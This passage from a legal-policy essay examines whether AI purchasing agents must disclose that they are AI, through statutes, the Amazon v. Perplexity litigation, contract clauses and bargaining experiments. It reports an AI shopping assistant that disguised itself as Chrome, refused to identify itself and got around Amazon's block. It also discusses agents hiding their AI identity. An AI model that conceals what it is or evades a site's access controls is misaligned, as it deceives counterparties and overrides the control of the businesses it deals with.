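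Rules against lying are also easier to write than disclosure rules. The Commission has to define an AI system, an interaction and a proper human review, and it still leaves unclear whether a buyer who clicks "approve all" every morning has done such a review. A court deciding whether a buyer lied about the engineers' approval of an alloy needs none of these definitions, and it can apply the same rule to a human buyer who tells the same lie.

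People ask whether they are dealing with an AI only when they suspect it, which weakens this view, because an email from a plausible stranger in purchasing gives the sales manager no reason for suspicion. Supporters might answer that if she never thinks to ask, she probably doesn't care. This is often true of the sale itself, because she would sell the same castings to anyone who paid, but it is less true of how she bargains. If she told "Marta" about a gap in April's production schedule because she took the question for small talk, she would have cared a good deal whether "Marta" was an AI.

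### Would honest agents get worse treatment?

Another argument against a duty to disclose is that it makes agents easy to refuse. If the foundry can recognise an agent, it can ignore it, put it at the back of the queue or quote it a higher price. A buyer that disclosed its agent would then do worse than one that hid it and wasn't caught.

The best evidence for this comes from online shops. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and let Amazon block any agent it likes. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that the AI company Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block its shopping assistant. Amazon has a commercial reason to block such assistants. It earned $19.8 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, and PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) points out that when an agent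 buys a product without displaying the sponsored listings, Amazon loses an advert it could have charged for.

Businesses can also have good reasons to treat agents differently. Manic (2026), in *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways*, notes that agents do things on a customer's behalf that the customer would not do. A foundry might reasonably limit free samples or engineering time if one agent can send it forty enquiries in a morning. The next section covers experiments on whether sales staff bargain differently with a declared AI.

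The argument also conflicts with the rest of this view, because supporters who rely on the foundry's freedom to walk away can hardly complain when it walks away from agents. If refusals are the problem, the law could require disclosure and also restrict refusals. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would do roughly that for the largest consumer platforms, which would have to admit agents whose providers had registered, but nobody seems to want to force a foundry with twenty employees to negotiate with them.

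### What American bot laws cover

Suppose the pump maker and the foundry are both American and Marta never mentions being AI. Whether this breaks a bot-disclosure law depends on the state. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) compares the state laws in force in January with the FTC's standard for deception. Colorado and California have since passed new laws.

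| Law | Whom it protects | What triggers it | Does it protect the foundry's sales manager? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's BOT Act | Any person in California, including a company | Intent to mislead about the bot's identity and the content of the message, to promote a deal | Possibly, but rarely |
| New Jersey | A person, in connection with selling or advertising merchandise or real estate | Use of a bot | Arguably |
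| Maine | Consumers | A bot that may mislead a consumer into thinking it is human | No |
| Utah | Consumers, and clients of state-regulated professionals | The consumer asks, or the professional uses generative AI in a high-risk interaction | No |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Consumers | Automation materially influences a consequential decision about them | No |
| California's AB 1609 | Customers of very large businesses who live in California | A chatbot that is likely to mislead a reasonable person | No |
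| FTC Act | Mainly consumers | AI involvement that is both unexpected and material | Probably not |

The BOT Act, which took effect in July 2019, may not help her because of the intent it requires. It protects "another person", and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)*, an analysis of a later bill, confirms that "person" includes companies. But under California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a company using a bot breaks the law only if it intends to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message and so encourage a purchase or sale.

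If an employee of the pump maker chose the name "Marta" because suppliers reply faster to a person, the employee arguably meant to mislead suppliers about the agent's identity. But the request itself was genuine, because the pump maker really did want a price on 5,000 castings. If the employee had also told the agent to claim falsely that the company's engineers had approved an alloy, the message would also have deceived the foundry about its content. The foundry would then usually have an ordinary misrepresentation claim anyway.

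The BOT Act also applies only "online", which means on a public-facing website, web application or digital application. The chat window of an online marketplace would fit that definition, but a private email probably would not. The foundry can't sue under the act itself. Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* explains that regulators and plaintiffs would have to try the state's unfair competition law instead.

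New Jersey's law is broader, since it requires no intent to deceive. According to DLA Piper, it covers any bot that communicates with a person about the sale or advertising of merchandise or real estate, and it requires disclosure at the start. The sales manager could argue that this includes Marta, because castings are goods and the pump maker's purchase is the foundry's sale. But DLA Piper thinks all the state chatbot laws apply only to conversations with consumers. Lawmakers who wrote about selling and advertising were also probably thinking of the seller's bot, and Marta is the buyer's.

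Maine and Utah limit their rules to consumers more clearly. In Maine, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the bot misled or harmed anyone. Utah's general rule lets a seller stay silent about using AI until the consumer asks, which is close to what supporters of this view want for everyone.

The FTC has no special rule for bots in ordinary sales. As DLA Piper describes the standard, a company has to disclose a chatbot if people wouldn't expect one and knowing about it would likely affect what they choose or do. The FTC has sometimes acted against frauds on small businesses, so the foundry could be protected too. But the agency would still have to show that knowing Marta was an AI would likely have affected the foundry's decisions, which is hard in an ordinary order for castings.

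### Colorado retreats and California hesitates

Colorado passed a broad disclosure rule and then abandoned it. Its 2024 AI act would have required companies to tell consumers when they were interacting with AI, even if no important decision was at stake, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop the act in April 2026, and the US Justice Department filed its own complaint two weeks later. On 14 May, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

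Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the replacement law covers automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions about consumers. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it. Such decisions concern matters like jobs and loans, so a company's order for castings is far outside the law's scope. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reported in July that the FTC had proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override even this narrower law.

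California has considered a much broader duty in AB 410, which Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced in February 2025. The bill would have extended the BOT Act beyond selling and elections. As the Assembly committee described it, every bot would have had to disclose that it was a bot before any interaction, answer truthfully when asked, and not mislead anyone about what it was. The committee proposed putting these duties on whoever uses the bot and adding a way to enforce them.

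AB 410 would have been far more useful to the sales manager, because she would not have had to prove why the pump maker hid the AI. She still would not have learned from it who the buyer was. The bill passed the Assembly, but a committee held it on 29 August 2025 and it went no further (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 410*, 2025, status page).

The bill that did become law, AB 1609, is much narrower. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), it applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may never present a customer service chatbot as human. They must also disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person would be likely to think it was human, so the law bans misleading silence as well as lies.

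The sales manager can't use either rule. AB 1609 defines a "customer" as a natural person who lives in California, and she is the one selling. The law also exempts phone lines, chat lines and other channels used only for communication between businesses. Lawmakers therefore seem to have left out dealings between companies on purpose.

An older Californian rule is closer to the Commission's duty to name the principal. Before an automatic dialling device plays a recorded message, a person must give, live, the name, address and telephone number of the business behind the call, and disclose if the recording uses an artificial voice. But the rule was designed for robocalls, and it is uncertain whether an agent that holds a conversation would count as an automatic dialling device.

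The penalties are small compared with Europe's 15 million euros. AB 1609 allows up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, and only public prosecutors can bring a case. Colorado's attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. These amounts could still add up for software that talks to many people. If a court treated 300 misleading chats as separate violations of AB 1609, the maximum would be almost $3 million.

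### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main American dispute over an agent that wouldn't identify itself is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. The case is about consumers, but a foundry with an ordering website could copy Amazon's rules.

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) define an agent as software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a person or organisation. An agent that uses Amazon must:

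- put "Agent/" and its own name in the user-agent string of every request it sends
- not imitate human typing or browsing, or solve the puzzles that websites use to keep software out
- answer truthfully when asked whether it is a human or a computer
- not get around any measure that blocks or limits agents
- stay away altogether if Amazon asks it to.

These terms cover disclosure that an agent is AI much more thoroughly than disclosure of its principal. The agent must give its own name but doesn't have to say who it is shopping for, presumably because Amazon can see which customer has logged in.

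Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) gave the company's version of events in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter of 31 October 2025. Kaba wrote that in 2024 Perplexity placed orders for customers through a handful of its own Amazon accounts, which made returns difficult, and that Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser shopping in customers' accounts while Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the assistant, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, according to the letter, Perplexity released a version that got past the block.

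Kaba argued that Amazon needed to recognise agents to protect customers' data and the quality of its service. For example, he cited reports that attackers could manipulate Comet's assistant, and noted that the assistant didn't offer to add an item to an existing delivery. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Perplexity instead accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition.

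Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under two laws against hacking, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and its Californian counterpart, not for breach of its terms. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. Mondaq reports that she found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect.

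On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Its reasoning depends on how the assistant works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains step by step:

1. The browser on the user's computer loads a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
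4. The assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court took "whoever" to mean a person. It treated the assistant as a tool, however advanced, so the user was the one accessing Amazon. That distinguished the case from an earlier one in which a company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

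The court also worried that Amazon's argument might make Perplexity's users criminals for helping the company trespass. The CFAA is a criminal as well as a civil law, and courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The claim under California law failed for much the same reason as the federal one.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the judges either. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the judges thought shoppers who got a poor result would blame the assistant they had chosen, not Amazon.

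On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Perplexity out and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court.

### What the ruling decides about disclosure

The ruling decides little about disclosure, even though the missing user-agent string was at the centre of the dispute. The judges found no "access" by Perplexity, so they didn't need to decide whether hiding the assistant made the access unauthorised. Amazon therefore probably can't use these two hacking laws against Perplexity for an assistant that works this way, whether or not the assistant identifies itself.

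The ruling doesn't give agents a right to stay anonymous. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left claims such as torts undecided. McCarthy (2026) quotes these limits in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In a comment on the same page, the law professor Eric Goldman points to a footnote that leaves Amazon free to control access through its terms for users. The court also didn't decide whether presenting Comet as Google Chrome was a misrepresentation.

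The decision is less reassuring for Marta's vendor than for Perplexity. A purchasing agent often runs on the vendor's own servers. If it logged in to the foundry's ordering website from there, the vendor's computers would be in direct contact with the foundry's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that direct contact, or more control by the AI company, could change the result. The foundry would still have to show that the visit was unauthorised, which would be difficult if its order page invited any customer to log in.

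Opinions on the decision depend partly on whether people see Comet as the user's tool or as an uninvited visitor to Amazon's site. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision because, it says, large companies too often use the CFAA to bully the makers of helpful tools. Goldman is more torn. He worries that people could face serious legal trouble for ordinary browsing if every website could enforce whatever limits it wrote, but he also asks why the law shouldn't back Amazon's wishes when the company had made them very clear.

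For supporters of the deception-and-contract view, this is a fairly good outcome. A hacking law is a poor way to enforce honesty, and Amazon can still rely on its terms. An earlier case suggests that terms can work. In the Ninth Circuit, the data company hiQ defeated LinkedIn's argument that collecting public profiles violated the CFAA. But, as Ropes & Gray recounts, a district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping data and using fake profiles. The two companies eventually agreed to a judgment against hiQ for $500,000 and a permanent ban.

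However, Amazon's easiest contract claim is against the customers who send the assistant, and few shops want to sue their customers. Since 14 August 2026, most such disputes would also go to private arbitration, one customer at a time. PPC Land notes that an award in one customer's case would not set a precedent for the next, so the public may learn little about whether Amazon's disclosure rule is enforceable.

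### Disclosure clauses between companies

Amazon already applies similar rules to businesses. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* describes an Agent Policy in Amazon's contract with the companies that sell on its site. Sellers' agents must identify themselves as automated at all times and stop if Amazon asks. The policy covers tools such as software that adjusts a seller's prices throughout the day.

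Companies that trade directly can be more precise. A buyer can put its requirements in a supplier code, which is a set of standards that its suppliers promise to meet, and a supplier can put its own in the contract of sale. For the castings, the foundry might want terms roughly like these:

- The pump maker will name itself in the first message of any negotiation and say whether a person or an agent is handling it.
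- An agent will answer truthfully if anyone at the foundry asks whether it is AI.
- A manager at the pump maker must sign any order above 200,000 euros.
- The pump maker will not pass the foundry's prices or drawings to another company's agent without permission.
- If the pump maker breaks these terms, the foundry may cancel the order until production begins.

The last term matters because the foundry would struggle to prove that it lost anything by not knowing Marta was AI. A court might agree that the pump maker had broken its promise but award next to nothing. A right to cancel gives the promise some force without anyone having to work out what the sales manager would have said to a human.

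In the EU, contract terms like these can't replace the notice that Article 50 requires in the conversation itself, but they can add what the Commission left out, such as the signing limit and the rule on passing information to other agents.

Subcontractors are harder to reach, because a contract generally binds only the companies that agreed to it. If the foundry wants the haulier's agent to identify itself, the pump maker has to put that duty in its contract with the logistics company, which then has to put it in its contract with the haulier. Lawyers call this a flow-down clause. If either company uses an old template without the clause, the haulier has no such duty. Even if every contract contains it, the foundry may have to complain to the pump maker, which then has to pursue the haulier through the logistics company. The foundry is unlikely to start that process over a driver's booking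 message unless something has gone badly wrong.

The clause also doesn't cover a first approach, because the companies have no contract yet. The foundry could partly solve this by stating in its quotation that the price is open only to a named company, and that an order isn't binding until a person at that company confirms it. Marta could still bargain, but the foundry wouldn't start making moulds until it had that confirmation.

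### What public buyers ask bidders

Governments buy enough to set terms that a foundry can't. The British government's procurement policy note on AI, first issued in March 2024 and reissued as PPN 017 in February 2025, gives public buyers model questions they can use to ask bidders whether they used AI to write the tender and whether the service they are offering includes AI. The note doesn't ban AI-written bids, and the answer about using AI to write the tender is for information only and isn't scored.

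That last point partly answers the worry about worse treatment, since officially a bidder can admit to using AI without losing marks for it. An evaluator who dislikes AI-written text may still mark it down and give other reasons, and the bias would be hard to prove.

The White House budget office took a more flexible approach in its April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22. The office asked federal agencies to consider whether a particular contract should require the supplier to disclose its use of AI in doing the work. An agency might want disclosure from a contractor that assesses benefit claims but not from one that mows lawns.

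Both documents concern AI that helps to write a bid or do the job. Neither includes a clause for AI agents that negotiate with a public buyer's staff, so a buyer that wanted one would have to write it.

### Suppliers that cannot bargain

The obvious reply is that small suppliers don't get to write the contract. Amazon published its seller rules on 17 February 2026 and applied them from 4 March, 15 days later. EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform* explains that a seller accepted them by continuing to sell. A small seller could agree or leave, and had no realistic way to ask for matching disclosures about Amazon's own agents.

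The foundry is in a similar position with a large customer. Its quotation may require a person to confirm every order, but the customer's order form may say that only the customer's terms apply. If that customer buys a third of the foundry's output, the sales manager probably won't argue. Companies like Amazon, which could protect themselves in other ways, therefore tend to get disclosure through contract, while suppliers that know much less about the other side tend not to.

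Supporters of this view have two decent answers. Small suppliers could use standard terms written by a trade association, which would spare them the legal work and make the request for disclosure look routine. The law against misrepresentation also protects companies of any size, so the foundry could complain about a lie even without a contract clause. But the customer can refuse the standard terms, and the law doesn't help if the sales manager never asks whether the agent is an AI.

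The law also may not prohibit every lie about being AI. If Marta claims to be a person, a court might not consider the lie material to an order for castings, and the foundry would then have no remedy. Lawmakers could close this gap without a blanket duty to disclose by requiring any agent to answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is AI, even if the answer doesn't affect the value of the deal.

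Utah already has a rule like this for consumers, Amazon imposes one by contract, and AB 410 included one. Extending it to businesses would put very little burden on honest buyers. The pump maker could keep its price limit secret and wouldn't have to mention that Marta is an AI until a supplier asked. A small foundry that asked would get the same answer as Amazon, though its sales manager would still have to think to ask.

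## Do people deal differently when told the other side is AI?

If the foundry's sales manager asks and learns that "Marta" is software, she may carry on as before, in which case the answer did the pump maker no harm and was of little use to her. But if she quotes a higher price or stops replying, the answer mattered to both companies, and the pump maker had a motive to keep quiet. Researchers have measured whether people deal differently with an AI by telling some people that they face one and comparing them with people who think they face a human.

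### Two experiments from 2019

The best-known result comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to scripted telephone sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not disclose what they were sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

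Customers found the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic when it disclosed that it was AI, although it was just as competent as when it didn't. Luo and colleagues found that the negative effect of disclosure was smaller if the customer had experience with AI or if the bot disclosed itself late. European companies can't delay disclosure, because the Commission wants the notice given no later than the first interaction.

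In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against either a person or a learning algorithm. In this game, each player gains in the short run by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers told about half of the players truthfully whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the rest the opposite.

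Players cooperated slightly more with bots (46% of the time) than with humans (41%). But they cooperated about ten percentage points less with bots they knew were bots than with bots they thought were human, which removed the bots' advantage. The gap lasted through all 50 rounds.

### Quotes from real suppliers

The closest evidence to the castings order comes from Alibaba 1688, a Chinese marketplace where companies buy from wholesalers. For *AI and Procurement* (2022), Ruomeng Cui, Meng Li and Shichen Zhang worked with a trading company that buys car accessories there. Suppliers received price requests from a chatbot, a woman or a man. In one version of the experiment, the buyer also signalled that a smart algorithm was helping to choose the supplier.

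The researchers collected just under 4,000 quotes. Emory Business' *If we deploy automation without thinking strategically about intelligence, too* gives the average discounts:

| Buyer | Plain request | With the algorithm signal |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 18.01% | 22.57% |
| Woman | 19.15% | 18.76% |
| Man | 20.96% | 21.04% |

If the foundry's list price were 48 euros a casting, a plain chatbot would pay 39.36 euros and a man 37.94, a difference of about 7,100 euros on 5,000 castings. With the algorithm signal, the chatbot would pay less than either human.

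The suppliers also charged women more than men, and that gap was wider than the gap between women and the plain chatbot. An employee who hides the AI to get better prices might therefore do best to give it a man's name.

The experiment compares chatbots with people rather than disclosed chatbots with undisclosed ones, so its results are weaker evidence about disclosure than they seem. Cui told Emory that suppliers know they are dealing with a machine when it just keeps asking for prices, so some of the difference may come from how the bot behaved. An agent in 2026 can chat about furnace schedules like an experienced buyer, so without a label a supplier would find it much harder to tell that it is AI.

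Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, did vary whether the chatbot said it was AI. Their voice chatbot telephoned 11,000 truck drivers for YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform, to ask whether they could take a load. The logistics company's agent would do roughly the same with the castings. Drivers were about 11 percentage points less likely to respond when the bot said at the start that it was AI.

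The wording of the disclosure may explain part of the drop. In the transcripts Xu and colleagues published, the disclosed bot opens by calling itself "an AI customer service", while the other bot introduces itself only as the dispatcher. A driver who hears "customer service" may expect a survey or a sales pitch rather than an offer of work. Disclosure had no measurable effect on drivers' intention to accept the load. The experiment doesn't show whether disclosure would have changed how they bargained, because a person discussed the price with them later.

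The team also gave the bot hesitations such as "um" and "uh". A disclosed bot that hesitated got about as many responses as an undisclosed one that didn't hesitate. Among bots that hesitated, disclosure still lowered the response rate by about five and a half percentage points. A company can apparently recover most of the responses it loses through disclosure by making its bot sound more human, which works against the purpose of disclosing.

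### Bargaining with a labelled opponent

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated the effect of being labelled AI by using only human players. They put 2,234 Americans into online groups of three to divide 12 points, worth real money, in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Each player's screen labelled the other two "Human" or "AI", and nobody knew their own label.

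In groups with both labels, "AI" players earned £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by "Human" players. "AI" players were slightly more likely to be left out of a deal, but about 71% of the gap came from worse terms when they were included. A "Human" player facing one opponent with each label opened by offering 3.3 points to the "Human" and 2.4 to the "AI".

The gap was £0.160 a round among participants who read that the AI players acted independently, and £0.148 among those who read that a person might have delegated decisions to the AI. The experiment can't rule out a modest effect of delegation, but it gives little reason to expect that suppliers will treat Marta like a human buyer once they know she acts for somebody. A named company with a good payment record might still do better than an anonymous person in a game.

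With a real AI, the effect was smaller. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people at the University of Osaka divide 100 points with either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and told them which. The two sides took turns making up to three offers, and waiting reduced what both would get. People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to a human and 38.2 to the AI. They accepted offers of less than half about equally often from a human (85.3%) and from the AI (86.0%).

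In a third version, the AI's earnings could end up as another participant's pay. This is closer to Marta's case, because whatever she saves goes to the pump maker. People now accepted 97.6% of the AI's low offers, but their own opening offers stayed at 38.3. Each version had only 26 people, so these numbers are fairly rough.

A much larger experiment suggests that the reaction extends beyond bargaining. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied 3,552 people in several two-player games (*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*). Fairness, trust and cooperation all fell when ChatGPT made the partner's decisions. But according to Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, people who were unsure whether an AI was involved behaved normally, and often secretly let the AI decide for them too.

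This is a problem for voluntary disclosure. While most companies don't say whether their buyers are AI, a sales manager who can't tell will probably treat them all as human, so the first company to label its agent bears the whole penalty.

### Do suppliers prefer a bot?

Vendors report much more favorable results. Pactum wrote in April 2026 that Walmart had found that 85% of suppliers would rather negotiate with a bot than a human. Pactum did not say how many suppliers answered, what they were asked or who asked them.

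Sourcing Sense, a procurement website, gives the more familiar 75% for Walmart's suppliers and traces it to the consultancy Deloitte. It credits the 85% to a different vendor, Nibble, which reports it across more than a million negotiations. Pactum may have applied Nibble's figure to its own customer. The 85% may not describe suppliers, because Fu and colleagues mention Nibble as a bot that the fashion retailer ASOS uses to haggle with shoppers.

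Neither figure comes with a published survey that an outsider could check. The suppliers in Walmart's programme seem to have known they were dealing with a bot, so their approval counts against the idea that professionals always react badly to one. But Sourcing Sense points out that small suppliers often receive an order with fixed terms and have nobody to call, so for them the choice was between a bot and no negotiation. A supplier may also hesitate to tell its largest customer that it dislikes the customer's new software.

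Even if suppliers do prefer dealing with bots, they may not give them good prices. In three experiments by Herold and colleagues, one with professional negotiators, people played suppliers negotiating with a ChatGPT-based buyer. A competitive bot won bigger discounts and better payment terms than a collaborative one, but suppliers trusted the collaborative bot more and were keener to deal with it again. Some suppliers may like a bot because it doesn't push them very hard.

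All the participants in those experiments faced a chatbot, so the results can't show the effect of disclosure. They do show that two agents built on the same model can be very different to bargain with, which makes "AI" a rather uninformative label.

### Prejudice or sensible caution?

People disagree about what it means when disclosing an AI leads to a worse result. On one reading, it is prejudice. The sales manager dislikes bots, so she ignores Marta's request and loses a profitable order, while the pump maker loses a good foundry. Both would have been better off if she hadn't known she was dealing with an AI.

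Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare hiding that a bot is a machine with orchestras auditioning musicians behind a screen so that the jury can't discriminate against women. They don't think machines deserve fairness for their own sake, and they think the people who deal with the machines should decide whether to allow concealment. But a bot can't ask someone for permission to pass as human without giving itself away, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance.

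On the other reading, the sales manager is reacting sensibly to real differences between software and human buyers. Software can send 300 enquiries as easily as one, so each is less likely to become an order. It can also make claims that nobody has checked, and it doesn't get tired of haggling. A supplier who knows this might spend less time on the quote, ask for written confirmation or quote a higher price to leave room for haggling. If Marta gets a better price by hiding what she is, it is because the supplier didn't know to take those precautions.

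The drop alone doesn't show which reading is right, since we would expect it under both. A better test is whether people who know they are dealing with AI end up better or worse off by their own standards.

By that test, the prisoner's dilemma experiment suggests prejudice. Players who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that their partner was a bot and that people seemed to do better if they treated it like a human, but these players cooperated no more than those who hadn't received the advice. Fu and colleagues also cite work by Erlei and others in which many people preferred a human opponent to an AI even when that cost them money.

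The sales calls are much weaker evidence of prejudice than they first appear, because Luo and colleagues measured purchases, which benefit the seller. A customer who hangs up on an unexpected call about a financial product may have lost nothing and may even have saved money.

The Alibaba quotes fit the idea of adjustment better. Suppliers who simply disliked machines would probably not have given their best discount to a machine that seemed cleverer. Cui thinks the suppliers assumed that the plain bot had no market expertise and couldn't make decisions. Once it signalled that an algorithm was comparing suppliers, they quoted more competitively. Godazgar and colleagues also cite research in which AI agents avoided the usual penalty if they acted fairly, but not if they were selfish or too generous. People in that study were apparently responding to how the agent behaved.

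The group bargaining results don't fit either reading very well. Players earned £0.805 a round in groups where every label said "Human" and £0.768 where every label said "AI", so the label reduced earnings only slightly. In mixed groups, it mostly moved money from "AI" players to "Human" ones. This looks more like people feeling free to take more from a machine than like a mutual loss or caution. Godazgar and colleagues leave the cause open, but list a willingness to exploit cooperative AI among the explanations others have proposed.

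If that happens in business, disclosure gives the foundry a bargaining advantage at the pump maker's expense. Buyers would then have good reason to resist disclosure, and legislators would need a better reason to require it than giving sellers that advantage.

An experiment with real foundries could give much better evidence. An agent would send genuine enquiries to several hundred of them and tell a random half that it is AI. Researchers would record each foundry's quotes, its profit on the orders it won, its unpaid invoices and the hours it spent on enquiries that came to nothing. If the informed foundries lost good orders and gained nothing, that would support the view that they were prejudiced against AI buyers. If they wasted less time and made fewer bad deals, the uninformed foundries would have been missing useful information. A further group would be told that the agent is AI and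 shown how often its past enquiries had led to paid orders. If this group's quotes matched those from foundries that thought the buyer was human, reasonable doubts about the buyer probably explain why the other informed foundries quoted differently.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment, so it also remains unclear whether the fact that a negotiator is AI is legally material. A price gap of a few per cent would help a foundry argue that this fact affects real deals. But materiality usually depends on what a reasonable person would care about, and a court might disregard the gap if it thought the gap reflected only prejudice.

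### From shoppers to sales managers

The 79.7% drop is almost certainly larger than what Marta would see. The customers in that experiment were receiving a sales call and lost nothing by refusing. The foundry's sales manager has a sales target and is hearing from someone who wants to buy 5,000 castings. The truck drivers, who also stood to earn money, responded about 11 percentage points less often. On Alibaba, the plain chatbot paid 1.4% more than women and 3.7% more than men. These are different measures in different settings, but the effects are smaller among people whose income depends on answering, as one would expect.

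Some of the evidence is also old for this field. Customers in 2019 and suppliers in the Alibaba experiment probably associated chatbots with rigid scripts. A sales manager in December 2026 may expect an AI buyer to know the market price and compare twenty foundries at once. The Alibaba result suggests that she might then quote a lower price to an agent that says it is AI, rather than a higher one.

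Professionals also deal with the same companies for years, which gives them time to learn, though the evidence on learning is mixed. Godazgar and colleagues found little sign that the gap changed over ten rounds, but they cite a partner-choice experiment by Jiang and others (2025) in which people learned to prefer trustworthy AI partners to humans. We also can't infer much from ten rounds of a game with strangers about how a foundry would deal with a pump maker that has paid eighteen invoices on time. By then the foundry's sales manager has a payment record, which is much better evidence about the pump maker than an AI label.

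A long relationship makes concealment riskier, however. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) consistently found that people lost trust when they admitted using AI in their work (University of Arizona, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). They lost even more when a third party exposed them. The penalty for admitting it was smaller among evaluators who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it didn't disappear, and it didn't matter whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

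These experiments concern a person who uses AI as a tool, such as a buyer who has AI draft an email and then checks it. European law doesn't require her to disclose that, and the results suggest that people would trust her somewhat less if she did. They might also punish her for it. Niszczota and Gruetzner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, found that participants gave up some of their own money to destroy earnings of people who had relied on a language model. This behavior fits prejudice better than caution, because it left both sides poorer.

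But if being found out costs more than disclosing the AI, whether hiding it saves the pump maker money depends on the number of orders. Hiding the AI might save it about 7,100 euros on a single purchase from a foundry it will never use again. Over five years of monthly orders, somebody at the foundry will probably phone, ask for Marta and discover that she is an AI.

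## Is there anything to disclose when both sides are machines?

Once the foundry's sales agent takes over from the sales manager, Marta may settle the price without anyone at the foundry reading a message. A notice that Marta is AI would do little good, because it would reach only another program. European rules don't cover such exchanges when nobody intends the output to reach a person. But the contract still binds both companies, and either can lose money because its agent lacked information about the other side.

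The foundry still needs to know which company is buying and how much Marta is authorized to spend on that company's behalf. The foundry's agent can get both facts from a signed credential.

The foundry might also want to know which AI model is bargaining for the pump maker, and whether its own agent runs on the same model or comes from the same vendor. The European Commission's Guidelines don't require Marta to disclose either, even to a person. Whether they should require it depends largely on how much the choice of model affects the deal.

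### A market of agents at Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, ran a test in which AI agents traded with each other on behalf of its staff. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees in San Francisco listed belongings they would sell and things they might buy. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes, and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised and haggled on Slack, the office's messaging service, and the employees could not step in.

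Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. These agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, which the employees honored by meeting later to hand over the goods. Because everyone in that copy had the same model, the evidence about unequal agents comes from two of the other copies, where the deals were only simulated and each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

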